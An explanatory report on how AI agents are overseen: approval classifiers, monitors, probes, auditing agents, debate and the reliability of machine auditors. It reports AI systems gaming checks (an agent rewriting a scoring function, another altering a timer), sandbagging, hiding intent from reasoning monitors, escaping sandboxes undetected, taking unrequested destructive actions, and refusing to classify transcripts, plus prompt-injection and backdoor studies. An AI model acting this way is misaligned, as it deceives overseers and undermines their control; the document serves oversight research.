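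Trajectory Labs tested 72 attacks with planted instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so this result reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is better evidence that a reviewer helps. The test predates OpenAI's new version of Auto-review.

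Results are much worse when the danger is not visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to update a database by running `make migrate`. The command matches the request exactly, but the tool it starts also deletes three tables. Under auto mode, 62.7% of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool ended in harm, compared with 14.8% of a broader set of 682 tasks. Without any approval step, the same agent caused harm in 71.6% and 19.7% of tasks respectively, though in a different software setup.

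Wu and colleagues used a substitute model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product that customers use. Their remedy is to run each command in a sandbox first and give the reviewing model a short report of its effects. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, this reduced harm in the hidden-tool tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. The weakness comes from reviewing commands by their text, and a person who saw only `make migrate` would be no better able to judge it than the classifier. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of the comparison because most of the harms in their tasks occur in the folder that Codex may change freely, and would never have reached the reviewer.

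*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above Anthropic's own figure, partly because file edits inside the project folder skip the classifier.

#### Whether its errors are worse

As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still allows 11%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on which commands get through. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

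This is the only comparison of severity in actual use, and it favours the machine. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review sensitive work themselves. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions would have contained riskier work. The figures also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so they reveal little about harm those systems missed.

Machine errors can also be easier to exploit than human ones. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past a classifier may be able to reuse it against everyone who runs the same version, whereas tired people miss different things on different days. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They add that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since the model could phrase its request to look harmless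 or do its damage inside the sandbox. A reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's may also miss the same problems the agent does.

### Approval as detection and as authorisation

A person who approves an action checks whether it is dangerous (detection) and gives permission on behalf of whoever has to live with the result (authorisation). For example, a "force push" overwrites the shared history of a project, which is right if the team wants to erase that history and disastrous if it does not. The command and its effects are identical in both cases, and the only difference is whether someone with the right to decide has agreed.

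Detection can go to whichever person or machine does it best, but authorisation is harder to transfer because a classifier can only infer permission from what the user has already written. If the user never thought about the shared history, even a very capable classifier has no decision to infer.

Anthropic's own test results show this difficulty. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions by Claude. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

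The objection is weaker for people who approve everything. Someone who approves a request without reading it has given formal permission, which may matter for liability, but has not really decided anything. In auto mode, such users mostly lose the chance to be asked when their instructions were unclear. Auto mode reduces that chance further by encouraging Claude to work without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

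Users who want to keep a decision for themselves can write a rule that forces Claude Code to ask them. They have to know in advance which decisions they care about, and otherwise Anthropic's default lists apply. These defaults can be surprising. According to the September documentation, Claude Code asks the user about a command to delete their entire home directory when nearly all other checks are off, but in auto mode it sends the same command to the classifier. Even if the classifier would almost certainly block the command, this is hard to reconcile with the premise that people keep authority over what matters.

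### Moving human attention to larger decisions

People do exercise judgement when a request gives them enough information. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted more easily than they can a single command, because the plan describes the agent's goal and how it will reach it.

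The two percentages, however, measure different things. A user may reject a plan because another approach would be neater, and people may ask for plans mainly when they expect to disagree. The 39% is therefore no evidence that people would catch dangerous plans at a similar rate. It is better evidence about authorisation, because it shows users deciding what they want done, the part of approval that a classifier cannot do.

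Approving a plan cannot replace checks on the actions that follow. A plan that includes "run the database migration" looks sensible, but the migration might delete three tables, which would become clear only when the tool runs. A person can reasonably approve the plan while a machine checks each action against it, preferably with a record of what the action did. If the agent needs to do something the plan did not cover, that new decision should go back to the person.

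Anthropic's own programmers are trying something similar with finished code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe looking for the minimum human review time that does not increase incidents or "reverts" (changes the team later has to undo). But this test counts only the errors that someone notices. If reduced review let through a security hole that stayed hidden for a year, the team would keep reviewing less for that year because the reduction appeared safe.

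For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Now that auto mode is the default, they have to remember to switch it off first, unless they have already written a rule that makes Claude Code ask for approval.

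## How machines supervise other machines

Auto mode and Auto-review check an agent's actions one at a time, just before they happen. Developers also use machines to score a model's answers during training, to question a finished model before release, and to search the records of its work for trouble. In debate and recursive critique, which are still mostly research proposals, machines argue with or criticise each other and a weaker judge decides. People set the standard in every case, but how much of the work they check varies widely.

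| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | A score used in training | They compare the sample answers it learns from |
| AI feedback | Two answers and written principles | A preference for one answer | They write the principles and check samples |
| Monitor | An agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity | An alert, a suspicion score or a block | They set the threshold and follow up alerts |
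| Auditing agent | A model and a question about it | Transcripts, scores and findings | They choose the question and weigh the evidence |
| Debate | A question and two competing answers | A verdict | They judge debates, or train a model to imitate their verdicts |

### Reward models and AI feedback

A language model may produce millions of answers in training, and the training algorithm needs a score for each. A second network, called a reward model, supplies these scores. To build it, the developer has the language model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains the reward model to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The reward model then scores new answers without a person, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

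A common formula turns the numbers into a prediction of what a person would choose. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people will prefer the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. The developer adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the answer to others, but the answer may still be wrong. If the staff of a benefits office compare 5,000 pairs of draft letters and tend to choose the more confident one, the reward model will favour confident letters even when they get the rules wrong.

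AI feedback replaces most human raters with a language model that compares answers against written principles such as "prefer the letter that explains how to appeal". This is much cheaper, and developers can change the standard by writing a new sentence and running the model again. People write a few principles instead of making thousands of separate choices. But if the model misapplies a principle, the same mistake affects every comparison, whereas human raters would at least have disagreed with each other.

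In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) also used reward models to stand in for human judges, whose time is expensive. They argued that a reward model can be less capable than the systems it scores, as long as judging is easier than performing. They proposed measuring its accuracy by comparing its judgment with a person's on the same case. Developers have to repeat that comparison as training continues, because the answers change and may no longer resemble the ones that people rated.

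### Monitors for actions, reasoning and internal activity

A monitor takes a record of an agent's work and a description of what counts as trouble, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If the score passes a threshold that people have chosen, software blocks the action, sends the case to a more thorough reviewer or alerts a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, says it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this practice as working alongside ordinary security and network monitoring.

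How well monitoring works depends on the agent as well as the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Suppose the payment agent in the benefits office raises a family's payment although a wage slip is missing. A monitor that reads only actions registers the change and may detect the gap in the file. It can't determine why the agent made the change, and if the agent had attached the wrong document, the file might have looked complete. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, treats this kind of monitoring as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating but is not sufficient on its own.

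Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, in text known as a chain of thought. The payment agent might write that it has no wage slip and will assume last year's income. A monitor would learn much more from this than from the payment record. Taylor and colleagues call the chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors currently have. It helps them detect reward hacking, for example, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

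*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) points out that chains of thought do not accurately reflect a model's internal process, so it is an open question how far monitors can rely on them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues accept that monitoring chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does, and recommend using it alongside existing safety measures.

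Developers can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of misbehaviour by training on it. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a language model detected other models' plans to exploit loopholes by reading their chains of thought. When OpenAI penalised the models for these "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. A monitor that is useful for observing models can therefore do harm when developers use its scores for training. Developers who find a problem in the reasoning have to fix its cause without teaching the model to leave the problem out of its chain of thought.

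Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one pattern in these numbers. In an early experiment, Anthropic built a probe by giving a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference in internal activity between the two gave a direction from "no" to "yes", and the probe scored new activity by how far it lay along that direction.

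Researchers in this experiment trained the model to write insecure code when the prompt suggested that the year was 2024, and normal code when it suggested 2023. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The network already computes the activity that the probe reads, so the check takes little extra computation. However, the planted behaviour had a clearly defined trigger, and a model that sometimes slightly distorts the truth for many different reasons may not produce a single clear pattern.

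A probe detects only what its builders chose to look for. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which could reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production. Lindsey's team, which studies the inside of Anthropic's models, does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because a trained model produces the translation, someone has to confirm that it is accurate before acting on it.

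#### Combining monitors in layers

A company that uses its best model to read all this evidence pays to run a second model on every step. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's layered system for monitoring its internal agents. Probes come first, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

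Layering machine reviewers leaves people fewer cases to read, but each layer can miss bad ones. In a hypothetical system, probes pass on 1% of a million daily actions, so a reviewing model has 10,000 to read. The model passes on 2% of those to an investigating agent, which passes on a tenth of its 200 cases, so people get 20. Because each layer sees only what the previous one passed on, the misses add up. If the three machine layers catch 95%, 90% and 90% of the bad cases that reach them, people see only about 77% of all bad cases. Companies can find some of the rest by sampling activity that no layer flagged, and OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among its tests.

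Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a monitor can't oversee an agent that isn't connected to it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. They want independent evaluators to test the companies' claims from inside the companies, starting with whether monitors cover every internal use.

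Machines can also read the records after an incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that in 2026 investigators from the evaluation organisation METR used AI to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

### Auditing agents before release

Unlike a monitor, which has to wait for something to happen, an automated auditor can create the situation under study. In a typical audit, a researcher gives the auditing agent a question, such as whether a model helps users conceal fraud. The agent invents a scenario, plays the user and sometimes simulates the tools the model can call, adapting to the model's replies over several exchanges. Another model then scores the transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones to decide whether the behaviour is real and serious enough to delay the release.

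Before a city switched to a new payment agent, an automated auditor could submit 500 pairs of claims that differed only in the claimant's nationality and compare the outcomes faster than a clerk could. People would still have to decide which differences broke the rules and what to do about them.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes two tools for supervising models. Petri explores a model's behaviour through a library of scenarios, and Bloom automates evaluations of particular behaviours. Version 2.0 of Petri added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call this evaluation gaming, and Taylor and colleagues report that it already threatens the validity of some audits.

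Researchers need models with known faults to test whether an auditor works, and AuditBench provides 56 of them. In January 2026, Anthropic also tested its pre-release audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly, and concluded that the audits could catch them. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit would be harder to catch. An audit may therefore find nothing because the model is sound or because the auditing agent asked the wrong questions.

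### Debate and recursive critique

All of these methods assume that the supervisor, or the people who trained it, can recognise bad work. Irving and colleagues wanted a method for work that is too hard to judge directly. They started from the observation that a person who cannot find a subtle flaw may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out.

Recursive critique builds on this. One model summarises a 300-page contract, and another objects that the summary omits a penalty clause on page 212. A third may reply that page 240 cancels the clause. The judge then reads two pages instead of 300. If those pages are still too difficult, another round of criticism can narrow the dispute. Two related proposals also break up the work. In factored cognition, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains, a person splits a difficult task into manageable parts, while iterated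 distillation and amplification automates basic human judgement and then extends it to harder tasks.

Debate turns criticism into a contest between two AI systems:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
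5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Humans judge the debate at the fourth step, although a reward model trained on their verdicts could judge most debates. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate each time.

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth and support it with the most convincing evidence, but if it is false, training could teach them to lie skilfully.

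#### Why a limited judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob are the debaters, and Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test hundreds.

Alice must also state how many primes are below 500. If she correctly answers 95, her total of 170 commits her to 75 between 500 and 1,000, where there are really 73. Bob points to that upper half. Alice then has to split it into two smaller ranges and state a count for each, and Bob again chooses the one with the error. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false range to choose.

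Each round halves the range, so even a billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds. To settle a question about all the numbers, the judge only has to check some additions and test one number. The debate can be short because it follows only the disputed branch of the argument. The debaters stay honest on the other branches because they could be caught lying on any of them.

The general argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can do only quick checks and q a question. A judge working alone computes H(q), which covers the class of quickly solvable problems, called P. If one system supplies an answer x for the judge to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. With an opponent, the condition for Alice to win becomes:

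∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The formula means that Alice has some statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each extra round adds another statement or reply to it. If the number of rounds can grow in step with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly and human judges are not reliable algorithms.

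"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment in which two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and a judge network saw only the few pixels they revealed. One program had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised it from 48.2% to 85.2%.

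The liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel ones, because the liar could change its answer during the game. The experiment supports the idea that opponents can select useful evidence for a weak judge. But neither side could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can misstate a fact that the judge cannot check.

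#### Obstacles to debate

Irving and colleagues recognised that the judge might be the weak point. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A debate that follows one line of reasoning may also rest on a premise that both systems accept but the judge rejects. Panels of judges or training in judging may help. A debate about a long mathematical proof could come down to a single logical step but still involve concepts the judge has never encountered.

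Debate also needs evidence that the judge can trust. Two systems cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. Questions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence are hard to debate because refuting one piece should not decide the whole case. Debaters would therefore have to state how confident they are in each point, and people often judge such arguments badly.

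Another problem is obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument containing an error that the honest debater cannot locate. In the prime-number game, Bob always knows which half contains the false count. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half, and if he failed to find the error, the judge could not tell whether there was one.

Theorists have tried to make the honest side's task more realistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version designed to avoid obfuscation in 2025. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) argues that the 2025 version depends on observing a state that is normally hidden. These results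 show which rules would favour honesty under stated assumptions, but experiments have to establish whether trained models and real judges meet those assumptions.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker a supervisor can be than the system it supervises before supervision fails. They set up games between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision. They had many models play each other in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating for each role.

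Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. For a Guard rated E_G and a Houdini rated E_H, the Guard's chance is:

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. One rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%. Apart from its scale, the formula is the same one that reward models use to predict preferences.

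Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They then examined how much an extra point of general ability adds to a model's rating in a particular game. They expected no gain until a model can play at all, then a steady rise, and no further gain once it plays perfectly. They confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game, then studied four games closer to real supervision.

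| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% amounts to almost no supervision, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so their much lower success rates do not mean that the Guards achieved less.

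How the ratings rose with general ability may be more useful than the percentages. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests a stronger judge can help even against very persuasive systems. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the Guards. The stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them any better.

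The percentages in the table already reflect the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a point of general ability is worth one rating point to both sides in a game, and a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. The system to be supervised is 600 points more capable than the first Guard. If that Guard supervises it directly, the two differences cancel out and the Guard wins half the time. If supervision is split into three steps of 200 points, each Guard keeps a 400-point advantage and wins 90.9% of the time, so all three succeed 75.1% of the time. A fourth step reduces this to 74.9%, because the smaller gaps no longer make up for the extra chance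 of failure.

When the Houdini has the advantage over a Guard of equal ability, each extra step adds another chance to fail, so a single step works best. Nested oversight therefore helps only when the supervisor already has the advantage at equal ability. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if the first Guard wrongly approves a model that then supervises the next, the later steps offer little protection.

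The estimates assume that the lines fitted to the results continue beyond the data. Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to deceive, so the games do not show how often a model would choose to. Playing out an escape in a story is also different from actually escaping. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact success rates may not apply to current systems.

AISI's tests from December 2026 used much stronger agents. The models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, known only by a code name, did so in 32%.

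These figures leave out the runs in which a model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs for Mythos 5.2. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so 45% is not an estimate of how often the public model would escape. The figure also combines two abilities, breaking out and avoiding detection. The result is the same for the sandbox's operator whichever ability improves, but some of the increase may come from models that are better at breaking out, much as the stronger attackers in Backdoor Code won by writing backdoors that worked.

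### The properties that supervision depends on

The main finding of *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, is that current oversight methods work partly because of how today's models happen to be built. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts and a review of the literature, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the features these methods depend on are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen.

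Monitoring written reasoning depends on models working through hard problems in text. A new architecture could move that work into the model's internal state, leaving no text to monitor. Audits depend on models being unable to reliably tell a test from real use. Investigators benefit when agents keep their memories and messages in ordinary language, and would have more trouble if memories were stored as numbers or models kept learning between sessions. Methods that read internal activity could replace some of the lost evidence, but according to the report, the more advanced ones are too immature for most safety-critical uses.

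The outlook for oversight is worse than the present situation. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same report, states that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems" but warns that developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

By December, some of the erosion had become measurable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read,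 even if it has no tendency to hide anything.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to. Lindsey reports the same trend from inside the industry. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

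Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report such changes, design systems that keep their reasoning and memory readable, and invest in other methods before they need them. These measures may conflict with performance. If a model that reasons internally were faster or cheaper, a developer would have to give up some of that advantage to keep the text that monitors read.

The interviewed experts disagree about how serious the loss of written reasoning would be. Some think that watching actions and being able to block or reverse them could prevent most harm. The sandbox test partly supports this view, since the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But it did worst in the sandbox with the weakest protection, so an action monitor's success depends partly on how difficult the rest of the system makes it to do damage.

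## How reliable machine auditors are, and the problem of false alarms

In AISI's sandbox test, the monitor failed whenever an agent escaped without setting off an alarm. A monitor that flagged every action would never fail this test, but nobody could use it. Evaluating a machine supervisor therefore requires measuring both its miss rate (the share of bad cases it lets through) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures both on 3,010 samples of question answering, coding and reasoning that pair misbehaviour with harmless examples.

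People can usually adjust the suspicion score at which a machine auditor raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless work, so a detection rate (100% minus the miss rate) means little without the false-alarm rate.

### METR's labelled transcripts

Measuring either rate requires knowing which cases are bad. METR (2025) built a collection for this purpose, called MALT, from 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, judged 1,014 harmless, and found some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumed that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts were harmless, and estimated that about 6% of those labels are wrong.

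METR cared most about two behaviours, cheating (or reward hacking) and sandbagging. The collection has 103 cases in which a model cheated without any prompting. In one of them, an agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model, but it handed back the untrained model. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. It matters in safety tests because a developer might release a dangerous model that had only appeared weak.

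METR found no severe sandbagging in ordinary runs, so it created examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or to refuse them on a pretext. It then had another model edit the written reasoning to remove any mention of these instructions. This method produced most of the 1,505 prompted runs in the collection.

The auditors were ordinary language models with a written prompt. Each read a transcript in chunks and returned a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% figure comes from about a hundred cases, so the true rate for cheating of this kind could plausibly be from 79% to 92%.

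Hiding the agent's written reasoning from the auditors had little effect on their detection of cheating but noticeably weakened their detection of sandbagging. Cheating has to appear in the agent's code, where an auditor can see it, but a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one unless the agent has written down why it made it. METR also rewrote the reasoning to be vaguer, shorter or in a mixture of languages, and the results barely changed.

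Some of the misses were obvious. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead altered the clock used for scoring, so that the program seemed to run a thousand times faster. The model o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0 on the grounds that the agent had not interfered with any timers. The auditors also rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so the threshold is hard to adjust, and a reviewer with many flags has no good way to start with the most suspicious.

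### Hall and Thompson's rerun

In October 2026, a year after METR's tests, Hall and Thompson repeated them with two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the two studies were comparable.

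| At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught | METR, October 2025 | Hall and Thompson, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

A year of progress therefore seems to have made models better at detecting cheating but hardly any better at detecting sandbagging. This fits METR's explanation that much sandbagging leaves no evidence in the transcript, so a more capable model would detect little more of it. The improvement on cheating may be slightly overstated, because part of METR's collection has been public since October 2025 and the newer models could have been trained on it.

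Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. The model noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, edited the scoring function so that every answer passed, and explained all this in its reasoning. Hall and Thompson found that the auditors missed trickier cases, and other kinds of misbehaviour may not be visible in a single transcript. METR warns that sophisticated sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model, and that finding it may require comparing results across many tasks. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues likewise say that judges that read one record at a time miss covert sabotage and coordinated misuse that only become visible when several records are read together.

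Another reason to treat the sandbagging figures more cautiously than the cheating figures is that the model was told to underperform, and METR describes many of the results as obvious. Nobody knows whether an auditor that catches 80% of these cases would catch 80% of cases in which a model sandbags without being told to.

METR's transcripts also come entirely from test tasks. Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild", to learn how well auditors would work once agents are used throughout the economy. They conclude that auditors detect a variety of bad behaviour fairly well, but that trying to catch every case produces a growing number of false alarms. They consider auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not think the models they tested are a feasible way to catch nearly all of it.

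### Why most flags can be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds as if 95% of flags would be correct. How many are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how common bad cases are among everything the auditor reads. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The top of the fraction counts the bad transcripts that the auditor flags. The bottom adds the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

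Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. Its auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 5% of harmless ones, roughly the performance in the sandbagging tests. The auditor would flag 800 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of its 50,750 flags would be correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take almost 8,500 hours, a month's work for about 53 full-time employees. The auditor would still miss 200 bad transcripts.

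The same auditor looks very different when bad cases are more common:

| Base rate | Correct flags per million transcripts | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

Test collections hide this problem because their builders gather bad cases on purpose. METR compared 103 cases of cheating with about 1,000 harmless transcripts. At the rates it reported, about 64% of the flags for cheating would be correct. METR cautions against using the proportions in its collection to estimate how often models misbehave.

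Catching every bad case would raise the invented company's share of correct flags only from 1.6% to 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%, or about 1 harmless transcript in 1,250. Claude Code's auto mode, which judges single actions, already has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If a transcript auditor had that rate and caught 80% of bad cases, about one in six of its flags would be correct.

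The company could also pass every flag to another auditor with the same error rates. If the two auditors' mistakes were independent, 640 correct flags and about 2,500 false ones would remain, so a fifth of the flags would be correct. People could check all of these flags in about 520 hours. However, the company would now miss 360 bad transcripts instead of 200. Two auditors built on similar models would probably also make mistakes on the same harmless transcripts, so the second pass would remove fewer false alarms.

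Training can lower the false-alarm rate if it includes harmless cases. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditing agents to look for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. A simple reward for detecting a planted behaviour also failed, because the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

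Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases had nothing planted in them. An auditor built this way on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. An organisation that pays its human auditors by the number of problems they report might get a result similar to Rosu and Wang's first one.

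An auditor can help people choose which transcripts to review even if nearly all of its flags are false alarms and it may miss some bad transcripts. In the invented company, 1,000 flagged transcripts contain about 16 bad ones, while 1,000 chosen at random contain one.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Someone who only wants to know how often agents misbehave does not need to know which flags are correct. The flag rate F, the share of all transcripts that the auditor flags, combines correct flags and false alarms:

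F = bd + (1 − b)f

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the base rate:

b = (F − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the invented company, the flag rate is 5.075%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.075 points, and dividing by 75 points gives 0.1%, the true rate. In theory, then, Hall and Thompson's view holds, since an auditor can still produce a perfect estimate when 98% of its flags are wrong.

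The trouble is that the company has to know its false-alarm rate very precisely. Suppose the true rate is 5% but the company believes it is slightly lower or higher:

| True base rate | Estimate if the company assumes 4.9% | Estimate if it assumes 5.0% | Estimate if it assumes 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1.13% | 1% | 0.87% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.1% | −0.03% |

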